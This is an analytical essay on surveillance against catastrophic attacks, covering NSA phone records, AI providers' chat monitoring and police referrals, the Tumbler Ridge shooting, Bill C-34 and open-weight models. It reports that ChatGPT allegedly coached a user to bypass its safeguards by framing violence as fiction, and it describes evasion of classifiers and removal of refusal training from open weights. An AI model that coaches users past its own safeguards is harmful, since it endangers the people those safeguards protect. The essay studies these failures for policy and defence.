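A police force that prevented 297 out of 300 murders would be extremely successful, and about one person would die for each murder it failed to prevent. If each plotter could instead release a pathogen that kills millions, three failures could be a catastrophe. If an average of three plotters go undetected and each is certain to succeed, the formula from the previous section gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one successful attack.

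The same formula also gives the best argument for such a system. If only one attempt in a hundred would succeed, the chance of at least one successful attack is 95 per cent without the system and 3 per cent with it. Imperfect surveillance therefore helps much more when attacks are difficult than when they are easy, and Bostrom's argument is about easy attacks.

A government could miss fewer plotters by having the system flag weaker signs, but it would then flag more innocent people. The table below assumes that the system gives everyone a suspicion score, and that the scores of plotters and of innocent people follow two bell curves of equal width. The centers of the curves are assumed to be 5.4 standard deviations apart, which produces the rates in the example.

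| Setting | False-positive rate | Plotters missed, on average | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.01% | 13 | 30,000 | about 105 |
| As in the example | 0.1% | 3 | 300,000 | about 1,010 |
| Lenient | 7.7% | 0.01 | 23 million | about 77,000 |

The strict setting comes close to Bostrom's ratio but misses 13 plotters. The lenient setting cuts the chance of missing even one plotter to 1 per cent, but it flags one person in 13. Combining the strict setting's low false-positive rate with the lenient setting's low miss rate would require the curves to be 7.7 standard deviations apart. Real scores would not follow such neat curves, especially at the extremes, but any system would face a similar trade-off.

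It would also be very hard to check whether a system performs this well. To be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 99 per cent of plotters, testers would have to see it catch about 300 in a row. For the lenient setting they would need about 90,000. Engineers can test software that matches photographs against known illegal images on as many examples as they like, but no country has records of 300 people who tried to kill millions. Testers could stage mock plots, but these would contain only behaviour the testers had thought of.

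### What improves the odds

Combining warning signs helps if they are independent. Suppose a population of 300 million includes 300 plotters, and two warning signs each appear in 90 per cent of plotters and 1 per cent of innocent people. A system that flags only people who show both signs flags 0.01 per cent of innocent people, or 30,000. It catches 81 per cent of plotters and misses the other 57. In practice, the signs often occur together for innocent reasons. For example, a biology student who reads about toxins may also buy laboratory supplies. If a fifth of the innocent people with one sign also have the other, the system flags 600,000 innocent people.

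Adding more signals can make attackers harder to find. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) points out that as the number of monitored attributes grows, more innocent people match several of them by chance. If a system tracks 100 independent attributes, each of which fits 1 per cent of innocent people, and flags anyone who matches at least two, it will flag 26 per cent of the population. Combining signals works when investigators decide in advance which combination matters and have good reason to expect it in plotters.

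Another approach is to screen only people who have rare skills or materials. If a million people are capable of an attack and plotters are no more common among them than elsewhere, screening them at the example's rates flags about 1,000 innocent people instead of 300,000. The ratio of innocent people to plotters among those flagged stays at about a thousand to one. It improves if plotters are more common in the group than in the general population, which is likely when people join the group by doing something an attacker has to do. Suppose 100,000 people a year buy a controlled item, and 200 of the 300 plotters are among them. Screening the buyers would catch 198 plotters and flag about 100 innocent people. It would miss the 100 plotters who never bought the item, so the method works well only if few attackers can do without it.

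Reviewing flags in stages reduces the harm to innocent people. If a second check clears 99 per cent of the innocent people flagged in the original example and keeps 95 per cent of the plotters, 3,000 innocent people and 282 plotters remain. A third check with the same rates leaves 30 innocent people and 268 plotters. The harm to people cleared early may be slight, perhaps a few minutes of an officer's attention that they never learn about. But each check also misses some plotters, and the total missed rises from 3 to 32. The later checks must also use new information, because a reviewer who looks at the same data as the software will tend to make the same mistakes.

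### The record of bulk telephone collection

The US National Security Agency's (NSA) telephone-records programme, which the contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, is the best-documented attempt to fight terrorism by collecting data on nearly everyone. The NSA collected records of most Americans' calls, showing who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said, and kept them for five years. Analysts had to start from a number that they had documented grounds to link to a terrorist group, and could then follow its contacts for up to three steps. If each person calls 40 others and no contacts overlap, three steps reach about 65,600 numbers.

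The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan federal agency, had access to classified files on the results. The government had listed 12 counterterrorism successes to which the telephone records contributed. According to the board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), the records made no concrete difference to the outcome of any investigation involving a threat to the United States. In five of the 12 cases, they helped investigators rule out an American link to a foreign plot. In the other seven, they mostly duplicated what the FBI had learned by other means.

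One of the seven was a 2009 plot by Najibullah Zazi to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered it through targeted surveillance, by reading the email of an al-Qaeda courier it was already monitoring. The telephone records later supplied a number for one accomplice, but the FBI already knew about him. Following up this lead took more than 100 agents from the FBI's Denver office alone, and no police force could investigate 300,000 people that thoroughly.

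The only unknown suspect the programme arguably identified was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI had investigated him before. *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (Bergen, Sterman and colleagues, 2014), a study for the think tank New America, gives the sum as $8,500. It also notes that the FBI waited two months after the NSA's tip before tapping his phone, although officials had defended the programme as a way to save time.

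Officials also argued that the programme could have prevented the 11 September 2001 attacks. The hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar had phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego, and the NSA listened to the calls without knowing where he was. PCLOB replied that the CIA already knew he had a US visa and had failed to put him on a watchlist, and called this "a failure to connect the dots, not a failure to collect enough dots". The NSA also knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked telephone companies for that one number's records.

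Two of the board's five members disagreed with this assessment of the programme's value. Elisebeth Collins Cook argued that helping investigators set aside false leads and concentrate on likelier threats is useful and can even protect privacy. Rachel Brand argued that the programme's main benefit was immediate access to the records in an emergency, so its value might become clear only when the next large plot came. The majority answered that the programme had given no warning of the Zazi plot, the attempted Christmas Day bombing of an airliner or the attempted Times Square bombing. Brand's argument is stronger for catastrophic attacks, which are too rare to give a programme a track record. But it could also justify keeping any programme that had never worked. Even Cook agreed that the government had not yet shown that this programme, as designed, justified its risks to privacy.

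### How investigators discovered plots

Bergen and colleagues examined how investigations began into 225 people whom the United States had charged with terrorism since 2001, or who had died before prosecutors could charge them. The most common identified source was tips from families and local communities, at 17.8 per cent, followed by informants at 16 per cent and reports of suspicious activity at 8.4 per cent. Bulk telephone records accounted for at most 1.8 per cent, all from the Moalin case, and surveillance of foreigners abroad under a separate law for 4.4 per cent. The public record did not show how 27.6 per cent of the cases began.

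Wittes (2014), in *A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report*, objects that the report uses the wrong sample. The NSA mainly watches foreigners, and its best operations may disrupt a plot abroad without anyone facing an American court. Information can also matter late in a case, for example to find out whether accomplices are still active after a bombing. Wittes adds that 24 of the 105 incidents in the study happened before 2006, when the law first enabled the telephone programme in its later form.

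His criticism seriously weakens the study's conclusions about foreign surveillance. It is a weaker defence of the telephone programme, which existed to find links inside the United States, because PCLOB examined classified cases, counted help at any stage of an investigation, and still found little benefit. The study does show that many plots came to light because somebody who knew the plotter spoke up. A lone attacker who confides in nobody would prompt no such tip, but would also have no contacts for telephone records to reveal.

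A narrower programme replaced bulk collection in 2015, but the NSA still received 434 million records in 2018, including duplicates, covering more than 19 million phone numbers, according to PCLOB. *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020) says the programme led to 15 intelligence reports between 2015 and 2019, only two of which gave the FBI new information. One led agents to vet a person and take no further action, and the other led to a foreign intelligence investigation. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019 over compliance problems.

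This record is strong evidence that collecting more data does not automatically uncover more plots. It is weaker evidence about Bostrom's Panopticon, because a camera that shows a man growing bacteria in his garage provides information that no list of phone calls contains.

### Attackers whom the authorities already knew

Many lone attackers were known to the authorities before they acted. The FBI interviewed Tamerlan Tsarnaev in 2011, two years before he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon. In 2020 armed British police were following Sudesh Amman, a convicted terrorist just out of prison, when he stole a knife from a London shop and stabbed two people before the officers shot him dead. An AI company had flagged the attacker's account months before the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

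The most relevant case for biological and chemical attacks is Axel Rudakubana, who stabbed three girls to death at a dance class in Southport, England, in July 2024. Prevent, the British programme that tries to steer people away from terrorism, had received three referrals about him between 2019 and 2021. It closed the case each time, partly because he had no clear ideology, and a 2025 review concluded that it had done so too early. After the killings, police found that he had made ricin, a poison, at home. A freedom tag might have recorded him making it, but closer attention after the three referrals might have been enough without one.

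Cases in which the police already knew the attacker are easy to find because people look for them after an attack. Far more people are known to the police and never hurt anybody, but they do not make the news. Prevent, Britain's counter-terrorism programme, received nearly 7,000 referrals in the year to March 2024. If one of those people was going to commit a mass killing, a test that caught 99 per cent of killers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else would flag about 70 innocent people along with him. Officials would find it hard to choose among them, but they could work through a list of that length, and it would be drawn from reports by teachers, relatives and police instead of from everyone's private life.

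### What AI reviewers would change

AI reviewers would make checking flags much cheaper. If a human needs an hour to review each flag, one pass through the population at the example's rates would take 300,000 hours, the annual work of about 170 people. Daily screening would produce about 110 million flags a year and require more than 60,000 reviewers. If software could review each flag for a few cents, the cost of review would no longer limit how many people a government could watch.

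Cheap AI review raises the share of correct flags only if it also distinguishes plotters from innocent people better. It might do that by reading a person's whole history where a human officer would have time for one message, or by asking the person a question and checking the answer. It could also read everyone's full record, which would remove the need for a crude first filter that might discard plotters before anyone looked closely. But if a novelist and a plotter have left the same traces, no reviewer can tell them apart from those traces. Copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots, so a check by a second copy adds less than a check by a second person with different information. AI can therefore raise the share of correct flags, but a government could mistake cheaper review for more accurate review and screen far more people as a result.

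### How attackers adapt

A system's detection rate reflects how plotters behaved when it was tested. Once attackers know what the system looks for, some will avoid it, keep their plans to themselves, or make their actions look like ordinary work. They could also trigger false alarms to exhaust the reviewers. A system can lose value even when nobody tries to evade it. Members of PCLOB attributed part of the poor yield of the telephone programme's successor to changes in technology since the first version.

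Adapting to surveillance also hinders attackers. Zazi and his associates abandoned their plan after learning that the authorities were watching him. Someone who avoids phones, helpers and the usual suppliers works more slowly and makes more mistakes, which lowers the chance of success even if the system never flags them. This effect is weakest for attacks that need little help and few materials.

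Secrecy would slow attackers' adaptation, and Cook warned that publishing everything about a programme gives adversaries a guide to evading it. But a system that watches 300 million people needs many employees and contractors, and a single contractor exposed the NSA's mass surveillance. Designers would have to assume that attackers know roughly how the system works. They would need to look for signs that an attacker cannot avoid leaving, such as the purchase of an ingredient that has no substitute.

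## Monitoring what people ask AI services

Large AI providers that run models on their own computers already scan what all their users write. This is mass surveillance by companies instead of governments.

### From sign-up to the police

The table follows the process that OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes, with sign-up added at the start.

| Step | What the provider stores | Who sees it | Where it fails |
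|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Email address or phone number, sometimes payment details or an identity document | The provider and any firm that checks identities for it | A banned user opens another account |
| Automated classifiers | The chat and a score or label | Software | Dangerous requests look like fiction or coursework |
| Analysis across sessions | The account's history | Software | The user spreads the work over several accounts or companies |
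| Human review | The reviewers' notes and decision | Trained staff with limited access | Staff know nothing of the user's life outside the chats |
| Ban | A record of the closed account | Staff, and the user learns of the ban | The user goes elsewhere, forewarned |
| Referral | The report and the chats in it | The police | The threshold is too high, or the police don't act |

Signing up for a consumer chatbot usually takes an email address or a phone number, which a banned user can easily replace. Since 2025, OpenAI has also asked developers for a government identity document before letting them use some of its advanced models. Checking everyone's documents would make bans harder to evade and tell the police whom a report concerns. It would also make it harder to impersonate an enemy and make threats so that armed police raid the enemy's home, which is known as swatting. *People Are Furious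 That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* (Al-Sibai) raised that danger in August 2025, when OpenAI disclosed that it might report users to the police. But identity checks would leave the provider with a file tying each user's legal name to questions they may never have asked another person, and they would not flag an attacker with a clean record.

OpenAI checks users' chats and uploads with classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories such as "threat" and "harmless"), reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal files. Hash matching is the easiest of these to get right. Of the 15,079 child-safety reports that Anthropic (2026) made between January and June 2026, 84 per cent came from hash matching, and only 193 concerned conduct such as grooming or an imminent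 risk to a child. Such conduct may be rarer, but hash matching also cannot detect a new plan, because there is no known file to compare it with. According to TechCentral.ie, the Oxford AI safety researcher Fazl Barez thinks current technology cannot reliably tell a real plotter from a novelist working out a murder or a scientist studying dangerous pathogens. He argues that only patterns of behaviour across several sessions can identify a credible threat.

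OpenAI looks for such patterns within long conversations and across separate ones, which requires keeping the user's history. When the software flags an account, trained reviewers read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any earlier behaviour that seems relevant. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. Anthropic's privacy terms have allowed it to keep flagged chats for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven.

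Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. These figures combine threats of violence with other breaches, such as using the service from an unsupported country, so they are weak evidence of how many users are dangerous. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, just over a tenth of the cases appealed.

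OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but neither company's transparency page gives the number of police referrals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports that governments made 146 requests for the content of chats, 28 emergency requests and 620 requests for other data, such as account details, in the first half of 2026. Its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* gives 75, 10 and 224 for the previous six months. Because these figures don't include OpenAI's own referrals, outsiders cannot use them to judge whether its threshold for notifying the police is too high or too low.

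### The Tumbler Ridge accounts

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, whose chats described scenarios involving gun violence. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter*, some employees thought she intended real violence and urged senior leaders to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, explained that OpenAI had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold for alerting police required.

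Van Rootselaar used a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising banned users did not detect. On 10 February 2026 she killed two relatives at home, then five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public, and gave it to the police. The account presumably contained something that pointed to her, which the automated system had not used or had failed to match. An identity check at sign-up would probably have linked the two accounts, unless she had used somebody else's documents.

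OpenAI was also slow to come forward. According to TVN24's *OpenAI nie powiadomiło policji. Teraz rząd szykuje kroki prawne*, OpenAI representatives met British Columbia officials at a prearranged meeting the day after the shooting and did not mention their concerns about her. They asked for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police a day later.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its referral criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company can find an imminent risk, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025 under these criteria. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the software's thresholds for flagging violence. She dated the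 work with outside experts to "several months" before her letter of 26 February, so at least some of the changes seem to predate the shooting. If so, OpenAI did not apply the new criteria to the account it had already banned. A provider that lowers its threshold could recheck its recent bans against the new criteria.

Later reports suggest that the process also failed at an earlier step. In September the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had vividly described to Van Rootselaar how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. According to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), the magazine also reported that the chatbot had told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. If that is accurate, it raises the questions of why the model gave those answers and why no filter stopped them,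 in addition to why managers didn't call the police.

### What the courts have to decide

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The province claims that OpenAI designed an unsafe product, was negligent in not alerting the police, and could have prevented the shooting by following its own reviewers' advice, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. It wants OpenAI to pay for a new school and, according to 24tv.ua's *Канадська провінція подає до суду на OpenAI, вважаючи, що ChatGPT допоміг убивці*, a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Her party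 has since lost power, and she has urged the incoming Conservative premier to continue the case.

In November, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a federal judge to dismiss 41 suits, including the province's. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), they argue that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that they had no duty to warn the police. California law requires psychotherapists to protect people a patient seriously threatens, and OpenAI's lawyers say that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. On 17 December, the judge is due to hear OpenAI's request to move the case to British Columbia. *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026) reports that the province wants the case to stay in California, where the chat logs and the company's review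 records are.

OpenAI's lawyers also say that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that daily use fell from about 30 messages to about three in the months before the attack. If they are right, software that looked for a named target or growing activity would have rated her less dangerous as the attack approached. Outsiders cannot yet check this. OpenAI wants the full account history to stay sealed, arguing that disclosure could affect the police investigation, while the province and the school district propose blacking out only the sensitive parts of more than 4,000 pages. In a separate dispute, the company has asked a court to review the British Columbia privacy commissioner's order to hand over documents, according to CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

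### What Bill C-34 would and would not require

The Canadian government's main legislative response is Bill C-34, introduced by June 2026. The bill would create a digital safety regulator, bar children under 16 from social media and give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly. That duty includes reducing the risk that a chatbot produces harmful content and having protocols for crises involving suicide or violence.

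The bill would leave much open about when services should contact the police. The regulator could issue guidance on this, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*, and companies that broke the law could face penalties of up to C$20 million or 5 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But the bill does not itself require operators to search for harmful content, according to the law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*.

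The law's definition of a chatbot is also better suited to regulating companion services than to preventing catastrophic misuse. It covers services that are publicly accessible, converse in a human-like way and can simulate a sustained human-like relationship. Osler expects the law to cover general-purpose assistants, though it probably would not cover an assistant that a company restricts to its own staff. It apparently would not cover a specialised, non-conversational tool for designing proteins either, however dangerous the tool's output.

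In November 2026 the bill went to the House of Commons heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association told the committee that platforms might suppress controversial but lawful speech to avoid fines (CityNews, *Civil liberties group says digital safety bill risks censorship, 'shadow banning'*, 2026). On 1 December Marc Miller, the minister responsible, said he was open to reasonable amendments (HeadTopics, *Miller Open to Amending Digital Safety Bill C-34 Amid Censorship Concerns*, 2026). The bill must still pass the House and the Senate. In June the law firm DLA Piper (2026) judged that the bill's provisions were probably several years from taking effect, because most of the details depend on regulations not yet drafted.

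### Should companies have to report?

Ministers called for tougher rules about two weeks after the attack. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, AI minister Evan Solomon said internal review was not enough when public safety was at stake, and justice minister Sean Fraser threatened to legislate if OpenAI did not change its approach.

The case for a legal duty to report is strongest when a company knows something nobody else does. Its reviewers may believe a user is dangerous, but managers decide whether to report, and they must also think about customers' trust, publicity and the risk of a privacy lawsuit. A legal duty would remove that choice. It could also shield companies that report in good faith, and dangerous users would gain nothing by looking for the most discreet provider. Banks already have to report suspicious transactions, and American online services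 have to report child sexual abuse material when they find it.

Robert Diab, a Canadian law professor, rejects these comparisons because AI systems process enormous amounts of fictional, emotional and hypothetical talk about violence, and their providers lack the personal and psychological context that a therapist or police officer has. Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham University adds that therapists are trained to assess threats and answer to strict professional standards, and she warns that monitoring software could flag members of minorities more often. Michael Geist, who teaches internet law at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor emails and report on them, and that he sees no significant difference with chatbots. He thought OpenAI's high threshold sounded reasonable, but he wants companies to publish their standards and wants legislation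 if they refuse.

Diab also expects companies to over-report. If a company can be penalised for failing to report a killer but not for reporting a harmless user, such as a novelist, it has an incentive to report both. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. Those reports covered 126,226 pieces of content, so an analyst usually has something definite to examine, whereas a threatening chat may not show whether the user is dangerous. If one in a thousand of Anthropic's bans in the same period had involved talk of violence, a duty to report those cases would have produced 11,400 reports in six months, more than Britain's Prevent programme received in a year. Almost all of them would have concerned harmless people.

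Diab's objection about Tumbler Ridge itself is less convincing. Police and mental-health professionals already knew much of Van Rootselaar's history, including concerns about firearms, and he concludes that the deeper failures may lie in mental-health care and crisis response. He may be right, but a report from OpenAI could still have been useful. A few violent chats that would mean little to police coming from a stranger might have justified a visit to someone whose access to guns already worried them. Nobody can know whether a visit in June 2025 would have prevented the attack the following February.

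A narrow duty therefore looks more defensible than a broad one. It might apply only when a company's trained reviewers conclude that a user may seriously injure or kill someone. That would have covered Tumbler Ridge if the plaintiffs are right that two reviewers saw a credible threat. It would also leave out the great majority of flags. But a duty to report what reviewers find, without a duty to look, gives companies a reason to look less. Adding a duty to look would turn voluntary scanning into scanning required by the state.

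### An independent body between companies and police

Some people have proposed that an independent digital safety commission review worrying cases before they reach the police. The commission could employ clinicians and threat assessors, whom companies may lack. It could receive chats without the user's name and ask for the name only if the danger seemed real. The police would then get a short list of cases, and the commission would apply the same standard to every company.

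Diab doubts that this solves the privacy problem, since someone must still monitor private conversations at scale to find the cases. He is right, but OpenAI and Anthropic already monitor them, so the commission would mainly change who decides what happens next. A more practical problem is that chats without a name would be as ambiguous to the commission as they are to a company. To do better, it would have to check users against police or health records, and it would then hold the combination of data that worries critics. It would also add delay, so companies would need to go straight to the police in emergencies.

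### Biological and cyber plots

Someone who tries to make a pathogen with a chatbot's help has to ask technical questions. Detailed requests for help with making a dangerous virus spread more easily are revealing even if the user never mentions hurting anyone, because few people have an innocent reason to make them. Most of those who do are researchers, whose employers can confirm their work. School shootings are harder to detect this way because a shooter needs little technical help, so the provider has to look mainly for signs of intent. People often write about violence they do not intend, and nobody can easily confirm that a user is writing a novel.

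Refusing to answer also does more to prevent biological attacks than shootings. Withholding advice barely hinders a person who already has a gun, but it may stop a novice who cannot tell which DNA fragments to join. A provider can therefore give dangerous biological answers only to users who prove their identity and workplace, without first identifying who is planning an attack. Identity checks would then apply to a few thousand specialists instead of hundreds of millions of ordinary users.

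The referral threshold, however, suits biology badly. OpenAI still looks for a risk that is both imminent and credible, but a biological plot might take many months, and for most of that time no attack would be imminent. By the time the plotter is ready to release anything, they may have stopped asking questions. A sensible rule for biology would drop the imminence test and cover users who have sought the hard parts of a dangerous method without a legitimate reason that a reviewer can confirm. This would still miss a careful plotter who asked only questions that a student might ask, and it would be more likely to miss a trained biologist than a novice, because the biologist would need fewer revealing answers.

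In cybersecurity, the technical content of a request reveals much less about the user's intent, because defenders look for the same flaws as attackers and often use the same tools. The difference is usually whether the target's owner has given permission. When an AI model runs the tools itself, the provider may be able to see which computers the model is attacking and can ask for proof of permission. The provider may also be able to stop the attack without waiting for the police.

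### Sharing warnings between companies

A user banned by one company can still sign up with another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that people who misuse AI may use different models at different stages, so each provider may see only a harmless-looking part. OpenAI publishes reports on such cases so that others can recognise them. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) lists among the company's partners the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, and the Tech Coalition, a group of technology companies working together against child sexual exploitation.

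Companies can share descriptions of methods, such as a new way of disguising a forbidden request as fiction, with little harm to anyone's privacy. Sharing the identities of banned users would do more to stop a determined attacker, and would have mattered if Van Rootselaar had turned to a competitor in June 2025. It would also spread mistakes. If Anthropic had passed all its bans to other providers, the 42,000 it later reversed could have led those providers to ban innocent people too, who would have had to appeal to each company separately. Sharing only the identities of users whom trained reviewers consider dangerous would avoid most of this harm, provided that companies also had to tell everyone they warned when they reversed a ban.

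## Open-weight models and the shift towards monitoring people

A company can scan chats, ban users and call the police only if it hosts the model on its own computers. Companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai in China also publish open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and run the model on their own hardware. The company then cannot see what people ask, refuse to answer, ban anyone or take back the copies. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, people discovered only after the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and copies kept circulating after it was withdrawn.

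A model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests is part of its weights, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further and often remove the habit easily. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* mentions only one obstacle, which was that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task until AISI made a few repeat attempts. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can scan requests like any other provider, but an attacker can avoid such companies.

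### How long a dangerous capability stays behind a provider

In 2026 AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the scores don't show what either kind of model could do against a well-guarded target.

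Other estimates are similar. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI that tracks the gap, put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. On its general index of capabilities, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with the three months it measured in October 2025, so it isn't clear that open models are catching up overall. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

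A provider that discovers a dangerous capability in a hosted model can restrict it the same day. The restriction protects people only until an open model has the same capability, so the lag is the time available to prepare every other defence. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open models lag by four to seven months, they would match these two between August and November. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps, so these dates are only a planning assumption.

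Software companies can meet a deadline like that if they work faster than they do now. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Shipping each fix as soon as it becomes public would remove most of the opportunity for such attacks. The deadline is harder to meet in biology. Even the COVID-19 vaccine took eleven months, longer than any of these estimates of the lag, so a government that began work on a defence when a hosted model first showed a dangerous skill would probably finish too late. AISI's results cover only hacking, however, and the lag for biological skills could be different.

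The best open models are too large for an ordinary computer, so at first an attacker must buy or rent expensive hardware. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of leading models within a year. Until that happens, a company that rents out computing power may still be able to notice misuse.

### What is left to watch

The table lists the remaining places where somebody could detect an attacker who runs a model privately.

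| What to watch | How intrusive | How effective |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of weights | Moderate: a list of everyone who fetched a common tool | Poor: people can pass copies to each other |
| Rented hardware | Low if the firm checks only identity and scale of use, high if it reads the work | Fair for large models, none for a model that runs at home |
| Purchases | Low if only a few special items count | Good where an ingredient has no substitute, almost none for cyberattacks |
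| Personal devices | Very high: software inspects everybody's activity | Uncertain: a careful attacker uses a second, offline computer |
| Conduct | Low if police follow up tips, extreme if everyone wears a freedom tag | Tips miss people who confide in nobody; tags would catch physical work, but late |

Downloading a model is almost no evidence of intent, so plotters would be about as rare among the people who download one as in the whole population. Buying a controlled ingredient is much stronger evidence, but it comes later than the questions a hosted provider would have seen, so the police have less time to act.

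If an attack needs no special materials and the attacker runs the model at home, only the last two rows of the table still apply. Against a lone attacker, that leaves the kind of monitoring Bostrom described.

### Whether openness today means more surveillance tomorrow

Some people who worry about surveillance might therefore want to restrict open models. As long as a dangerous capability exists only in hosted models, a few companies can keep it from attackers by refusing a narrow set of requests. By the earlier formula, if an open model raised the number of capable people from 10,000 to a million, the police would have to stop 99 out of 100 attempts to keep the risk of an attack at about 1 per cent.

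One release is enough to cause this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a hypothetical research team that publishes a system with biological skills because doing so would speed up research and might save lives. Even if most other teams think the release is too dangerous, the least cautious team decides for all of them, and nobody can reverse the decision if that team is wrong. Bostrom's hold-out state creates the same problem.

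Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented at all. A ban is much easier to implement before the weights are published, when it applies only to the fairly small number of organisations able to train leading models. Once the weights are public, banning their possession would mean searching private computers, which is the surveillance the ban was supposed to prevent.

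But people who use hosted models are monitored too. Providers already scan the chats of hundreds of millions of users, while someone who runs an open model at home can ask about an illness or a marriage without anyone watching. Keeping models closed protects privacy overall only if providers limit their monitoring, for example by checking the identity of the few people who need dangerous biological answers. Restricting models in some countries also gains only a few months if a developer elsewhere keeps publishing them.

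The argument also assumes that attackers mainly lack the advice an AI could give. If they mainly lack materials, monitoring a few suppliers can be enough, whether or not the model is open. For cyberattacks, the natural response to a capable open model is faster patching, because watching everyone's computer use would be more intrusive and easier to evade. So the claim is convincing for a model that gives hard-to-find help with a catastrophic attack that needs only ordinary materials. Nothing in the evidence on novices suggests that such an open model exists yet.

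After an attack in which the killer used an open model, a government might demand device scanning even if controlling materials would work better, much as the United States began collecting telephone records in bulk after the September 11 attacks. This is a guess about politics, but the possibility gives open developers a reason to care about preventing even attacks that fall well short of devastating civilization.

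### Removing the knowledge before release

A developer can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that an attacker can't recover it by removing safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering text about biological threats out of the training data for some of them. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on such text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments), more than ten times as much as models that relied on safeguards added after the main training. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

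The filtered models could still use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues put it in the prompt, so a search tool could supply any of it that is on the web. Filtering therefore protects best against novices who don't know what to look for. The models were also far smaller than the leading open models of 2026, and a more capable model might work out some of what its developer had removed.

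Anthropic reported a weaker effect in 2025. It filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data, and the model's score on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Filtering had little effect on its performance on harmless tasks.

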